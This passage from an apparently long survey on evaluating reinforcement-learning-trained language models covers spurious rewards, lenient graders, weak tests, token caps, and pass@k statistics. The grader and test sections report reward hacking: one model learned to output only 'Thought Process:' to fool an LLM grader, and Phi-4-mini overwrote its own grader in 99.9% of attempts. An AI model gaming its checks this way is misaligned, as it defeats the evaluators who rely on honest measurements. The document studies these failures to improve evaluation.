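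Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, attribute the gains to the training algorithm's safety limit, and warn that such gains need not reflect genuine improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' account and studies how random rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recall. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the safety limit provides too weak a signal to explain the gains, and report similar gains in some Llama models. They propose that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

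Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that proposal with two versions of OLMo-2, saved shortly before and after its developers began training it on more task-focused data. They trained both versions on identical answers with identical random rewards, so neither could benefit from luckier rewards. The later version still gained more, averaging 13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of answers and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other. The problems were synthetic, which makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation.

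In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instructions around the question, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instructions, no run got above 23%. They conclude that the instructions bring out abilities the model already has. But the instructions also specify how to write the final answer, so the model may mostly have been learning the format. The best of 32 runs also may not be typical. In the experiment with identical answers, one run ended at 80.0% although the average gain in its group was 4.5 points.

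Format learning can't fully explain Qwen's gains from useless rewards either. Random rewards added about 10 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, useless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Better formatting should help on new problems too. However, it would help less where the model solves few of them, and 30 problems are too few to measure the difference well.

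Whatever the mechanism, evaluators can guard against it by trying several prompts on a separate set of problems and testing each model with the prompt that suits it best. They can also train a second copy of the base model with random rewards and compare the two. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate than the full gain of what the model learned from being told which answers were right.

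### Wrong answers that graders accept

A grader that occasionally accepts a wrong answer slightly inflates scores when the model answers once, but it inflates pass@k far more, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers passes. If the model never solves a problem and each wrong answer independently has probability q of passing, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

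| Chance that a wrong answer passes | 1 answer | 16 answers | 256 answers | 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 72.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% | 64.1% |

The second row describes a model that guesses a random whole number from 0 to 999, the range of answers on AIME. With 1,024 tries per problem, it would guess the correct answer at least once on about 64% of the problems.

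A model that can't solve a problem doesn't guess uniformly. It is more likely to answer with a small number, a number from the question, or the result of a common mistake. It will often be right by luck if the correct answer is 2, but hardly ever if it is 544. *MATH-Beyond* contains 13 problems that all 21 tested models failed, with 1,024 attempts per model on each problem. The correct answers include 290, 376, 544 and 813. The chance of uniform guessing missing a given one of these numbers in all 21,504 attempts is less than one in a billion.

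The total also changes if guessing succeeds more often on some problems than on others. Suppose the average false-pass rate is 0.5%, but all the false passes fall on one problem in ten, at a rate of 5% each. After 256 answers, nearly all of those problems falsely count as solved, which inflates the score by about 10% of the test. If every problem had the same 0.5% rate, the inflation would be 72%. The uniform calculation therefore shows that large k is risky, but it is a poor estimate of how many problems are falsely counted as solved.

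False passes also come from the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Language models used as graders are often worse. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500. Training can then teach a model to exploit the grader's weakness. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi cite, the grader tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

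The best check is to read the solutions, starting with problems that a model solved only once or twice in hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues did this by hand for some of the hardest problems. Requiring two correct answers instead of one also helps. With a false-pass rate of 0.5% and 256 answers, the stricter requirement lowers the chance of wrongly counting a problem as solved from 72% to 37%, but it also excludes some problems that the model did solve once.

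### Code that passes its tests

A program can pass weak unit tests without doing what the task asks. Some of the flawed tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct code, but tests in older benchmarks more often accepted incorrect code. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered pass@k by as much as 29%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests passed 15.3% of a base model's programs that stricter tests rejected. Inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the stricter tests had also rejected correct code.

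Weak tests matter more when the model trains on them. In the MBPP study, they inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. In a more extreme experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite its own grader. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts, while solving 1.2% of the problems.

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, apply a stricter standard than tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, measures the difference. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. Even after METR adjusted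 for this strictness, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjusted scores were 24 points below the test scores on average.

Maintainers rejected some of these changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because of poor style, so not every rejection means that the tests were wrong. For measuring gains, the differences between successive models are more informative than the overall gap. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more changes were good enough to merge, but more also passed the tests without working properly, so a rise in test scores can include false gains. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so test scores can also miss real gains.

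METR also found that the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. For just the leading models of their time, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so there's no good evidence that the gap is growing. The models had a single attempt, without the feedback that human contributors normally get, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

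The company Cognition has built the maintainer's standard into a benchmark, FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 projects. Each task lists conditions that a change must meet before the maintainer would merge it, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The model must also write its own tests, which must fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the fix can't be detecting the problem. A language model adapts the graders' tests to superficial choices such as function names, so that correct solutions aren't rejected. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that the next version gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online.

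In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition released version 2.0 of the benchmark in October, so these scores apply only to the original. They also measure more than problem-solving. In one task, Claude's code printed exactly the right warnings but failed because it sent the later lines of each message through a different function from the first. A maintainer may reasonably object to that, but evaluators testing whether training improved problem-solving should report working code and mergeable code separately.

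The most useful precaution when evaluating a model trained in rounds is to use stricter tests than the ones it trained on and to keep them where the model cannot read or change them. Evaluators first have to check these tests against a solution known to be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

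### Answers that run out of tokens

Evaluators cap the length of each answer to control costs, and an answer that reaches the cap before its conclusion usually counts as wrong. If training shortens the answers, more finish and the score rises, as probably happened with Zuo and colleagues' smaller Qwen model. Training can also lengthen answers, particularly when a model is distilled from one that reasons at length. The cap then hides a gain or makes it look like a loss, as happened with Xu and colleagues' distilled model.

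Suppose the base model finishes 95 of 100 answers within the token limit and gets 48 right, while the trained model finishes 70 and gets 46 right. The score has fallen by 2 points, but any of the unfinished answers might have been right. With enough tokens, the base model would score between 48 and 53 and the trained model between 46 and 76, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 28. Scoring only finished answers, which gives the trained model 66% and the base model 51%, doesn't solve the problem. Short answers tend to belong to easier problems, so the trained model's 70 are probably an easier selection.

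Giving models different token caps also distorts comparisons between them. In *MATH-Beyond*, the Qwen2.5-Math models could write up to 4,096 tokens and most of the others up to 32,768, in line with the recommendations for each model. That is reasonable for finding problems that no model can solve, but a score gap between a model with the short cap and one with the long cap would reflect the difference in caps as well as skill.

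Evaluators should report how many answers each model fails to finish beside its score. If more than a few percent are unfinished, they can let the model continue those answers under a higher token cap. The finished answers stay as they are, so this takes much less compute than repeating the test. Reporting scores at several caps is better still, because a model that needs eight times as many tokens for the same result is more expensive to use.

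Some answers will never finish, however high the token limit, because the model has started repeating itself. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math repeated itself more than Llama or OLMo. Rewarding it for avoiding repetition, whether or not the answer was correct, raised its score on MATH-500. This gain is arguably genuine, unlike one from learning where to put the box, because a model stuck in a loop hasn't given an answer that a better grader could have found.

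## How pass@k is computed and what it shows

When the grader works and the answers fit within the token limit, an evaluation records how many answers the model gave to each problem, n, and how many were correct, c. Pass@1 is the average of c/n over the problems. Pass@k uses the same counts to estimate the fraction of problems the model would solve at least once in k attempts.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about whether training helped. A trained model often scores higher than its base model at k = 1 but lower at k = 256. Much of the dispute over what RLVR teaches is about how to interpret this result, and arithmetic can settle part of it.

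### The chance of at least one success

If p is the solve rate of a problem and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For one problem, therefore,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the pass@k of a test is the average of this over its problems.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k a standard measure. The paper introduced HumanEval and Codex, OpenAI's early code model. It took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and added the estimator that almost everyone now uses. It also reported Codex's solve rates on three HumanEval problems, which show how much the benefit of more attempts varies between problems.

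| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | ~100% |
| Unscramble text rotated in groups of three characters | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

On the whole of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 answers is correct, but a user still has to find the correct one. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% within 100. When Chen and colleagues kept only the answer with the highest average probability per token, the model solved 44.5%. A user would need a perfect checker to get the pass@100 rate. Good tests sometimes give programmers nearly that, but most other users have no close equivalent.

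### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of answers

Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing more than k answers per problem (200, for k up to 100) and calculating the fraction of all possible groups of k that contain a correct answer. This is less noisy than measuring pass@8 by drawing only eight answers and checking whether any is correct, which scores each problem either 0 or 1.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If c of the n answers are correct, C(n − c, k) of these groups contain only wrong answers. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one correct answer:

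estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k wrong answers, every group contains a correct one and the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem and 2 are correct. The probability that a random group of eight contains neither correct answer is 8/16 × 7/15 = 0.233, because both must be among the eight left out. The estimated pass@8 is therefore 0.767.

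The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. Any particular group of k answers is k independent attempts, so all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over many groups doesn't change that expectation, even though the groups overlap.

Putting the observed solve rate straight into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. With 2 correct answers out of 16, the observed rate is 0.125 and the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − 0.875^8 = 0.656. Suppose the true solve rate is also 0.125, so that this estimate is exactly right. The same method would give 0.403 for one correct answer and 0.810 for three, which average only 0.607. Over all possible outcomes, its estimates average 0.574. The unbiased estimate for two correct answers, 0.767, is above the true value, but this makes up for the times when the model gets none correct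 and the estimate is 0.

The shortcut's error shrinks as the number of answers grows, so drawing different numbers of answers from two models can create a false gain. With 64 answers, the shortcut's estimate averages 0.635. An evaluator who drew 16 answers from the base model and 64 from the trained one would see an improvement of about six points on such problems even if the two models were identical.

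A more serious error is to count the wrong thing, such as unit tests, as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the example of an agent that submits one program, which passes 4 of 10 unit tests. If the tests are treated as samples, the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976. A second program that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a pass@5 of 1. Both programs failed, and a single attempt is not enough to estimate pass@5.

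Even when used correctly, the estimator is noisy when k is close to n. For a problem with a solve rate of 0.125, the standard deviation of the estimated pass@8 is 0.47 with 8 answers and 0.29 with 16. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the exact formula for the estimator's variance. The formula covers only the variance from sampling answers, not from the choice of test problems.

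Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that noise makes pass@k a poor way to rank models. They ranked 11 models on four mathematics contests, with 80 answers per problem, and checked how many answers each ranking needed to settle. On one contest, HMMT 2025, the ranking by average score settled after about 44 answers per problem and the rankings by pass@k after about 70. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the pass@k rankings often never settled. The comparison favours average score, though, because they treated the ranking by average score over all 80 answers as the correct one. A model's true rank can differ between k = 8 and k = 1, in which case more sampling shouldn't make the two rankings agree.

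Sixteen answers per problem aren't enough to determine pass@256 either. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe two models in an earlier, unrelated paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one answer per problem, both score about 50% and are indistinguishable, even though pass@2 is 75% for A and 50% for B. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove more generally that n answers per problem determine pass@k only for k up to n, no matter how many problems the test has. Any figure for a larger k is a forecast that depends on assumptions about how solve rates are distributed across problems.

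### Why the curves cross

Suppose a test has 100 problems of four kinds. Training makes the model more reliable on problems it already solved fairly often, and less likely to solve the hard ones. The table shows the average number of problems of each kind that the model solves before and after training.

| Problems | Solve rate | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 0.9 → 0.95 | 36.0 → 38.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 |
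| 30 medium | 0.3 → 0.7 | 9.0 → 21.0 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 |
| 20 hard | 0.02 → 0.005 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 3.0 → 0.8 | 19.9 → 14.5 |
| 10 impossible | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| All 100 | | 45.4 → 59.1 | 71.3 → 70.8 | 89.9 → 84.5 |

The same training raises pass@1 by nearly 14 points, leaves pass@8 about where it was, and lowers pass@256 by more than 5.

At k = 1, almost all of the change comes from the medium problems. The hard problems contribute little, since a drop from 0.02 to 0.005 on 20 problems lowers the expected number solved by only 0.3. At k = 256, both models solve every easy and medium problem, so their scores differ only on the hard ones. The curves cross between k = 7 and k = 8, where the shrinking advantage on medium problems equals the growing loss on hard ones.

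If the evaluators kept sampling, the curves would meet again. The base model's lead peaks at about 9.5 points near k = 92. At k = 1,024, the base model scores 90.0% and the trained model 89.9%. Both approach 90% because the trained model can still solve all 90 problems the base model could, though it needs about four times as many attempts on the hard ones. A lower pass@256 may therefore mean only that training made some successes rarer, not that it made any problem unsolvable.

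Pass@k has to be calculated separately for each problem and then averaged. The base model's pass@1 was 45.4% and its pass@8 was 71.3%. Calculating pass@8 directly from the average pass@1 would give 1 − 0.546^8, or 99.2%. That figure is too high because extra attempts don't help on problems the model always solves or never solves.

The solve rates in this example are invented, but real models show a similar pattern. Yue and colleagues plotted the solve rates of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mathematics test before and after RLVR. After training, more problems had solve rates near 1 or at 0, and fewer had rates around 0.1 and 0.2. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k at large k fell when they trained a small model only on problems it already solved at least seven times in eight, and rose when they trained it on problems it solved at most once in eight.

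Curves can also meet without crossing. Milletarì and Kundu found that a trained model had a clear lead at k = 1 on a benchmark of about 500 office tasks, but the lead was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost vanished at k = 20. In the example, this would happen if training raised the success rate on the medium problems and didn't change it on the hard ones.

### What zero successes prove

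Claims that a model "cannot" solve a problem usually rest on a run of failures. A model with solve rate p fails 128 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^128, which is 5% when p is about 0.023. So after 128 straight failures, we can be 95% confident that the solve rate is below about 2.3%. For n straight failures, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

That bound is far above zero. A solve rate of 1% is compatible with the result, and it would produce at least one success in most runs of 100 attempts. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

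The standard formulas do not reflect this uncertainty. When no answers are correct, the estimator returns 0 for every k, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of its standard error is also 0. A problem the model has never solved therefore appears to be measured without error.

In the 100-problem example, an evaluator who drew 128 answers per problem would expect to find 11 or 12 problems without a success before training and 20 or 21 afterwards. Ten of these are impossible for the model in both cases. The rest are hard problems on which all 128 answers failed by chance, which happens 8% of the time at a solve rate of 0.02 and 53% of the time at 0.005. Training made no problems unsolvable, though an evaluator could easily conclude from these counts that it made nine unsolvable.

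The 95% applies to a single problem chosen in advance. If a test contained 200 problems, each with a solve rate of exactly 2.3%, about ten of them would go unsolved in 128 attempts. It would be wrong to conclude that the model can't solve those ten.

### How reliably each problem is solved

Because a single pass@k mixes reliable successes with rare ones, Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting them separately. Their measure, Cover@tau, is the share of problems with a solve rate of at least tau (written τ). In the example:

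| Threshold τ | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 40% |

Training raised the solve rate above 50% on 30 problems and lowered it below 1% on 20 others, which the crossing curves had suggested only indirectly.

Pass@k can be calculated from Cover@tau. For a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k equals the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) from 0 to p. A problem therefore contributes at every threshold up to its own solve rate. Averaging over all problems, and writing G(τ) for Cover@tau, gives

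pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ

The weights in front of G(τ) add up to 1, so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@tau. At k = 1 all thresholds count equally, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@tau curve. For the untrained model that area is 0.02 × 90 + 0.28 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 45.4, as before.

As k grows, the weight shifts to thresholds closer to zero. At k = 8, half of it lies on thresholds below 0.083. At k = 256, half lies below 0.003 and 95% lies below 0.012. Pass@256 is therefore almost the same for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time and one that it solves 95% of the time.

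Dragoi and colleagues used the measure to compare several reinforcement-learning methods, all starting from the same Qwen2.5 model, on problems unlike those used in training. Two of the methods, GRPO and GSPO, had nearly the same pass@1 (17.9% and 18.0%). GRPO solved 22.7% of the problems in at least 20% of attempts, compared with 20.3% for GSPO, but GSPO solved 15.4% in at least 80% of attempts, compared with 12.0% for GRPO. Differences of this size could be due to chance, but they would not have been visible from pass@1 alone. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved only 1.1% of the problems in at least 80% of attempts.

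Cover@tau is also subject to sampling error, because the true solve rates are unknown and a problem near the threshold is easily misclassified. In the example, the true Cover@0.8 is 40% both before and after training. With 16 answers per problem, a problem counts as above 0.8 if at least 13 are correct, which happens a quarter of the time for a medium problem with a solve rate of 0.7. The measured Cover@0.8 would therefore rise from about 37% to 47%, a false gain of ten points. Thresholds near zero are even less reliable, because 16 answers are too few to distinguish a solve rate of 0.02 from one of 0.005.

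A stricter measure, usually written pass^k, counts a problem only if all k attempts succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, where one wrong refund in eight is a serious failure. For one problem it equals p^k, and the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Raising the observed solve rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high, whereas the corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives one that is too low. In the 100-problem example, the chance that all eight attempts succeed rises from 17.2% to 28.3%, while the chance that at least one of the same eight attempts succeeds falls by half a point.

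### Does a large k reward luck?

Dragoi and colleagues object to large k because it eventually credits a model for problems it solves only by guessing. They tested models on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per question, the untrained model reached a pass@k of 100%. This proves very little, because picking at random from those 30 values would solve about 99% of the questions within 128 attempts. On a harder version of the questions, the untrained model beat the trained ones at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply when a question counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of attempts were correct.

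The objection is strong for questions with few possible answers and weaker for others. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. They also found that the pass@k curves cross on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

Cover@tau also can't be used to distinguish luck from rare skill. A threshold of 0.05 excludes a problem that the model solves one time in 30, whether it guesses the answer or finds a valid proof. Distinguishing the two cases requires reading the answers.

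### Choosing k

For practical use, k should be the number of attempts the user can generate and check. An autocomplete tool gets one attempt. A system that writes programs overnight and runs them against good tests might get 100, so its developers have reason to care that training lowered pass@100.

Papers differ widely in their choice of k. Yue and colleagues regard k = 128 or even 1,024 as realistic. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, recommend values between 2 and 32, because a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck and makes models harder to tell apart. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) samples only eight answers per problem and stops at k = 8 to save computation, but still describes the result as a measure of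 expanded reasoning ability.

Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and needs 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. If a problem goes from unsolved to solved at k = 8, the most likely explanation is usually that the model could already solve it and now does so more often.

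Le and colleagues' range is also wide enough to let researchers choose a convenient k. In the 100-problem example, training raises pass@4 by about 6 points and lowers pass@16 by about 4, so someone who picks k after seeing the results can report either a gain or a loss. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the whole curve, from k = 1 to the largest k the samples support, and naming in advance the k they will base conclusions on. Drawing at least twice as many answers as the largest k also helps, because the estimate is noisy when the two are equal.

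### Temperature

A model's solve rate depends on its sampling settings. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so its answers are similar. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, but also more often wrong.

Varied answers lower pass@1 but help at large k, where one success is enough. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A model tested at a single temperature therefore scores below its best at some values of k.

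This matters for before-and-after comparisons because reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers less varied. At the same temperature setting, the trained model behaves somewhat as if its temperature were lower, which by itself would raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at large k. To see how much of the crossing this explains, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's at 0.6. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lost variety therefore explained part of the crossing in their experiments, though apparently not the main part. But matching overall randomness doesn't guarantee useful variety, such as different methods rather than different wording.

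The test is fairer if evaluators try several temperatures for each model and use the best one for each k. As with prompts, they should choose these temperatures using problems that are not in the test.

Another sampling setting, top-p, can rule out solutions altogether. Chen et al., Yue et al. and Le et al. all used a top-p of 0.95, which restricts each choice to the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. If every correct solution to a problem needs a token from the excluded 5%, the solve rate under that setting is exactly zero, however many attempts the model makes. Without the cutoff, the same model might solve the problem occasionally. Evaluators should repeat at least some of the attempts without it before concluding that a problem is out of a model's reach.

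## Whether training reaches problems the base model could not solve

Crossing pass@k curves have become the main evidence in a dispute about what RLVR does to a model. One side holds that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, and the other that it also finds new ones. If the first side is right, the base model limits which problems training can reach, and a developer who hits that limit needs better pre-training or a stronger model to distil from. If the second is right, more rounds of training can keep adding to the problems the model can solve.

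No number of failures proves that a model's solve rate on a problem is zero, so experiments can only test whether a trained model, given the same number of samples, solves more of the problems that the base model missed than chance would explain.

### The case that the base model sets the limit

Yue and colleagues published the best-known evidence for a ceiling in April 2025. They mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another group had trained these on GSM8K and the MATH training set, rewarding only correct answers. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for high scores on AIME 2024. They used six problem sets, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the two smallest, with a temperature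 of 0.6 and a cap of 16,384 tokens.

The prompts contained no worked examples, so the base models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical replies. This handicap inflates the gain from training at k = 1, but it also makes the results at large k more convincing, because the base models caught up despite it.

On every set, the trained models led with one attempt (k = 1), and the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

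The code results followed the same pattern. One 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, but its base model overtook it on LiveCodeBench and on stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP. DeepCoder-14B, a stronger coding model, also fell behind its base model on LiveCodeBench. These results are harder to dismiss as lucky guessing than the mathematical ones.

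Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In the part of LiveCodeBench they listed, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had missed.

The researchers read answers to GSM8K and AIME 2024 problems by hand to check that the base models weren't guessing. For AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the remaining AIME problems with solve rates below 5%, the base model produced at least one sound solution for five out of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model did so for four out of six. Both models evidently get some answers right by luck at this level of difficulty.

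Their claim that the base model already contains all of the trained model's reasoning is weaker. It rests partly on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers had about as low a perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. But the comparison covered only two problems, and an average can hide a decisive step. If the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write that answer.

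Yue and colleagues also trained their own models on 2,000 competition problems and tested them on 821 held-out problems from the same source. The table shows their GRPO results in percent.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out | Pass@256, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

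The first 150 steps brought most of the held-out gain and lowered the score at k = 256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, and lowered the score at k = 256 by more than 4 points. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three finished above the base model's 69.1%, by at most 0.6 points. So reinforcement learning doesn't always cause this loss, and much of it seems to come from training for too long.

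A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning and RLVR doesn't. But the distilled model was also trained on far more worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

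### The theoretical argument

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, gave the ceiling a theoretical basis in July 2025. As Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, summarise it, the original argument was that RLVR cannot take a model beyond the limits of its base model. The reasoning is easiest to follow from the training objective, which rewards correct answers and usually charges a penalty for drifting from the base model. Write q(y) for the probability that the base model gives answer y to a problem, R(y) for the reward (1 or 0), and 1/β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer the probability

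π(y) = q(y) · e^(βR(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β. If the base model gives every correct answer a probability of exactly zero, they all stay at zero.

Suppose the multiplier is 50. A solve rate of 2% then rises to about 50%, and a solve rate of one in a million rises to one in 20,000. In the second case, an evaluator who draws 256 answers will still almost certainly see no correct ones.

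Strict support, meaning everything to which a model gives nonzero probability, is a problematic measure because softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, gives every token some chance. Every finite answer therefore has some chance too, unless a setting such as top-p excludes it. The revised version of Wu and colleagues' paper acknowledges this and replaces strict support with "empirical support", the problems a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples.

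The formula also can't explain the crossing curves. Under it, training raises the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, so pass@k should improve at every k. The losses must come from training in practice, where the model learns from a few samples at a time and every update changes parameters that all problems share.

The multiplier can also apply more than once, because some developers periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the current model. Four resets with a multiplier of 50 each would, in principle, raise a solve rate from one in a million to 86%. The main obstacle is sampling. With 16 answers per visit, it would take about 62,500 visits to that problem, on average, to produce one success to learn from. This is a practical limit, which better exploration or partial credit could relax.

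### Prolonged training and its critics

Researchers at Nvidia tried to get past this obstacle with prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained it for much longer than usual on a mixture of tasks. To keep the model exploring, they penalized it for drifting from a reference model and regularly reset that reference. According to Sun and colleagues, the Nvidia researchers reported new reasoning ability on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly certain puzzles from a generator called Reasoning Gym.

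Wu and colleagues, whose team includes four of ProRL's developers, tested that claim with up to 8,192 answers per problem on mathematics and up to 16,384 on the puzzles. They also tested other trained models. They counted the problems that only the base version solved and the problems that only the trained version solved, which are called "gained" problems.

| Trained model | Parameters | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
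|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many losses as gains. The excess of losses is therefore convincing for ProRL, but the Phi model's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be chance. The raw ratio still makes the trained models look worse than they are, because the base models solved far more problems than they failed. ProRL lost 6.8% of the problems its base model solved and gained 5.7% of those it didn't. The 7-billion-parameter AceReason model lost 2.0% and gained 4.4%.

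Large sampling budgets also reward guessing, since 8,192 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 99.97% of the time. At this budget, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved all 30 problems of AIME 2025. The first version of ProRL solved 25 of the AIME 2024 problems and its base model solved 28, but the difference may come from correct guesses that the trained model no longer makes. The code results are better evidence. Across three sets of programming problems, the same version solved 16 that its base model did not and failed 37 that its base model solved.

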